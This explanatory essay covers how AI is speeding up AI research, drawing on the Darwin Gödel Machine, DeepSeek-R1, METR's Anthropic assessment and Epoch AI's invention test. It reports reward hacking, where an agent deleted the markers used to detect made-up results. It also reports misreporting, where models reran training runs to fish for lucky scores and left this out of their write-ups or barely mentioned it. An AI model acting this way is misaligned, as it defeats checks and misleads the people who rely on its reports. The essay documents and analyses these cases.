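AI can help to improve AI in three ways, which match the three meanings of culturally inherited intelligence. It can build better tools around a fixed model, which adds externalized intelligence. It can help to train the model, which changes the model itself, as learning to read changes a brain. Many agents can also search together for improvements that none of them would have found alone.

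### Tools, training and teams

A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software that controls what the model sees and which commands it can run. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, rewrites this software and leaves the model unchanged. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own failures and changes its code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

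After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20% for the original. It could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and it produced several solutions before choosing one. The new software also helped when the researchers swapped in a different model, as one would expect of a tool. The agents improved much less when each could build only on the latest version. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so the archive preserved useful lines of development, much as partial isolation did in the remedy game.

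DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came from changes to the model itself. DeepSeek gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times, and training made the reasoning in its correct attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not show this first version how to reason, but the model began to write longer solutions, check its steps and start again when something looked wrong. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

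DeepSeek then refined the model and used it to prepare about 800,000 examples for training smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the same competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error scored 47%. Learning from a more capable model worked better than independent discovery, at least with the amount of training DeepSeek used.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. Each copy had its own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one each method closed. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They made less progress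 when they all started from the same instructions, because they settled on similar ideas. Their best method brought no clear benefit when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

These methods can improve one another. A team of agents might find a better way to train models, and the next model might then make better agents.

### Henrich's equation without copying errors

In Henrich's equation, a skill improves when the gain from copying the best of *N* people exceeds the losses from copying imperfectly. Henrich did not write the equation for AI, so it serves here only as an illustration.

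A company can copy a model or an agent's code without error, which sets α, the amount by which a learner typically falls short, to zero. But perfect copies are all alike, so β, the spread of results, would also be zero and nothing would improve. AI agents therefore have to get their variation from experiments.

Suppose that *N* agents start from the same version, each tries one change, and all of them then copy the best result exactly. Let β now stand for the spread of the experiments' results, and suppose that a typical change makes no difference. The average gain in each round is

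β(0.577 + ln *N*)

This comes to 7.5β with 1,000 agents and 14.4β with 1,000,000. A thousand times as many agents would not even double the pace.

The number of agents matters more if most changes do harm, which is likely when people have already improved a system a great deal. Agents can discard their failures, so a bad round wastes time but doesn't reduce their skill. The table shows the average gain per round for typical changes of different quality.

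| Effect of a typical change | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5β | 14.4β | 1.9 |
| Worse by 4β | 3.5β | 10.4β | 3 |
| Worse by 8β | 0.3β | 6.4β | 21 |

In the last row, 1,000 agents usually find nothing, while a million usually find something. Very large teams may therefore be most useful for problems on which nearly every attempt fails. This depends on the results of AI experiments having the long upper tail that Henrich assumed for people, and nobody knows whether they do.

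The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. That may not hold, because agents built on one model tend to settle on similar ideas, as Anthropic's nine agents did.

Agents must also be able to tell which result is best. If every change is useless and scores differ only by luck, the best of 1,000 changes will still score 6.9β above the average, where β is now the spread of the luck, and the best of a million will score 13.8β above it. A larger team therefore needs more careful tests. Agents can also cheat on a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers scored its agents on how rarely they made up the results of commands, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect made-up results.

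The number of agents matters less than the number of experiments they have the computing power to run. OpenRSI, a project that is developing tests for AI research agents, lists a sample pretraining task in which each run takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. A thousand runs would occupy about 2,100 of these chips for a year, and a million would occupy about 2.1 million.

Finally, exact copying works only within one generation of models. A new model with a different design has to learn the old one's skills in training, so the copying loss α applies again. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, but the smallest model trained on its examples scored 28.9%.

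### What would count as a gadget for AI?

Heyes's theory is about people, so applying it to AI extends it. A gadget for AI could be a way of thinking that one model discovers and training installs in the next. The later model should be able to use it on unfamiliar problems without seeing the earlier model's notes. Versions that work better should be more likely to reach later models, since Heyes thinks selection makes gadgets effective.

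By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine's file editor is a tool and not a gadget, because the model does not change. A new fact a model learns is not a gadget either, because it is information to be processed rather than a mechanism for processing it.

Reasoning is a better candidate for a gadget. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, the first stage of training, they predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Training can evidently give a model abilities that better text prediction does not explain. In Heyes's terms, though, what a model learns from its own trial and error comes from nurture, not culture. DeepSeek's smaller models come closer to having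 a gadget because they learned reasoning from another model.

It is less certain that the first model discovered this way of reasoning. People also check their work and start again, and the model could have learned the method from what they wrote about doing so. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the earlier versions solved at least as many problems when given many attempts. Training had apparently made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. The imitation experiments raised the same doubt, because they too may have changed an existing ability instead of building one. Models that have since had far more reinforcement learning may give a different result.

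A stronger test would start with a method of reasoning that is missing from both human text and earlier models' attempts. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with examples of the method and one without, and then test both on a different type of problem from the one in the examples. If only the model trained on the examples could use the method, it would be reasonable to call the method a gadget.

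### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

The most detailed outside study of AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free.

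METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not due to faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the case for a faster pace, but they cannot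 properly check how much of it is due to AI.

Other explanations would also fit the public figures. Epoch AI found that the best score across all companies began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. If so, each company would have sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough.

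A single powerful model could also have produced much of the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could reflect a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. METR also included the scores of unreleased models, which make a jump alone unlikely. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the data fairly well with a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

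Future data could help separate these explanations. A one-off gain from reasoning training should not repeat. If AI is driving the change and keeps getting better at research, the pace should eventually rise again, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research, because most benchmark tasks have clear answers. Epoch AI's index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with companies' records of their own work. The estimated lengths were 33 times those AI managed inside OpenAI and 41 times those it managed inside Google.

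### OpenAI's loss and DeepMind's steady rate

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures and argued that companies should use such measures to set shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

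The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so this does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. The test sample was also small. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That curve also falls over time, and Kaplan gave the same warning about reinforcement learning.

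METR has offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend while indices of capability did not. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing out many words before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

AI may have contributed little to the faster fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing well, and the loss figures cannot rule it out because they measure only how much the models improved, not who or what improved them.

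Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* covers a different result from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

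In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could make a large contribution just by keeping progress steady. DeepMind might also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, so the October report is better evidence.

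### Can AI invent a training method?

These studies measure the pace of whole companies, where people and AI work together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of what a model can do alone. The researchers asked models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper on that method and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI.

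On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and it achieved only 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. This would be a serious problem for a large team because, as Henrich's equation shows, the best score out of many would depend more on luck.

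Newer models had probably learned about the paper in training, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method, then gave up after several failed experiments. These models already had the idea, so at least part of the difficulty was in carrying it out.

The test covers one invention, and AI has improved since. It also sets a high standard, because the researchers chose a successful method from a field where many people work and most attempts never become influential papers. A fairer comparison with human ability would give individual researchers the same task, time and chips. The test instead compares one agent with a successful product of a whole research community, and Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect the individual to lose.

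### One company or a whole field?

Some of these results fit Chollet's picture of progress as the work of a civilization. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning training sped up progress first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as a useful technique might spread between neighbouring peoples. The newer models in Epoch AI's test relied on a published human idea. METR's estimate for Anthropic also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

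Other results fit the idea that AI systems can speed up work on their successors within a single company. Anthropic can use its models before it releases them, and it withheld evidence that it thought could help competitors. DeepMind had access to the same published research and also used AI to write most of its code, but it reported no acceleration. Shared knowledge alone does not easily explain why only Anthropic sped up, although the two companies measured progress differently.

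A loop inside a company would still depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and much of its training data. But it would not need the whole world's research to speed up, so it could run much faster than Chollet expected. How long the company could stay ahead would depend on how quickly its methods leaked or others rediscovered them.

### How far computing power limits the loop

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for Anthropic's overall progress to double. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods, so if methods alone account for the acceleration, they have to improve more than twice as fast. For example, if better methods used to supply half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast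 for the total to double. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Finding better methods takes both labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra treats them as equally important, which makes the pace of discovery proportional to

√(*L* × *C*)

If *C* stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

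Under the same formula, experiments hold research back so strongly that ten times as much labour makes discovery only about 3.2 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, a company would need 100 times as much labour, or ten times as much of both labour and computing power.

This formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that extra labour always helps. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding moves the delay to the chips, power and checking that experiments require. The amount of code is also an unreliable measure of what researchers achieve. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this only that AI coding agents more than double what a researcher achieves, and some colleagues disagree even with that.

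METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR is also confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not rule out a shortage of computing power as a bottleneck, because experiments need computing power of their own. Computing power could limit progress less if AI learned to choose smaller and more informative experiments, but Epoch AI's test gives little sign that models could do this well by themselves.

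AI can also get more out of the chips a company already has. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly propose and test changes to programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If AI could keep finding savings of that size, about 70 of them would halve the training time.
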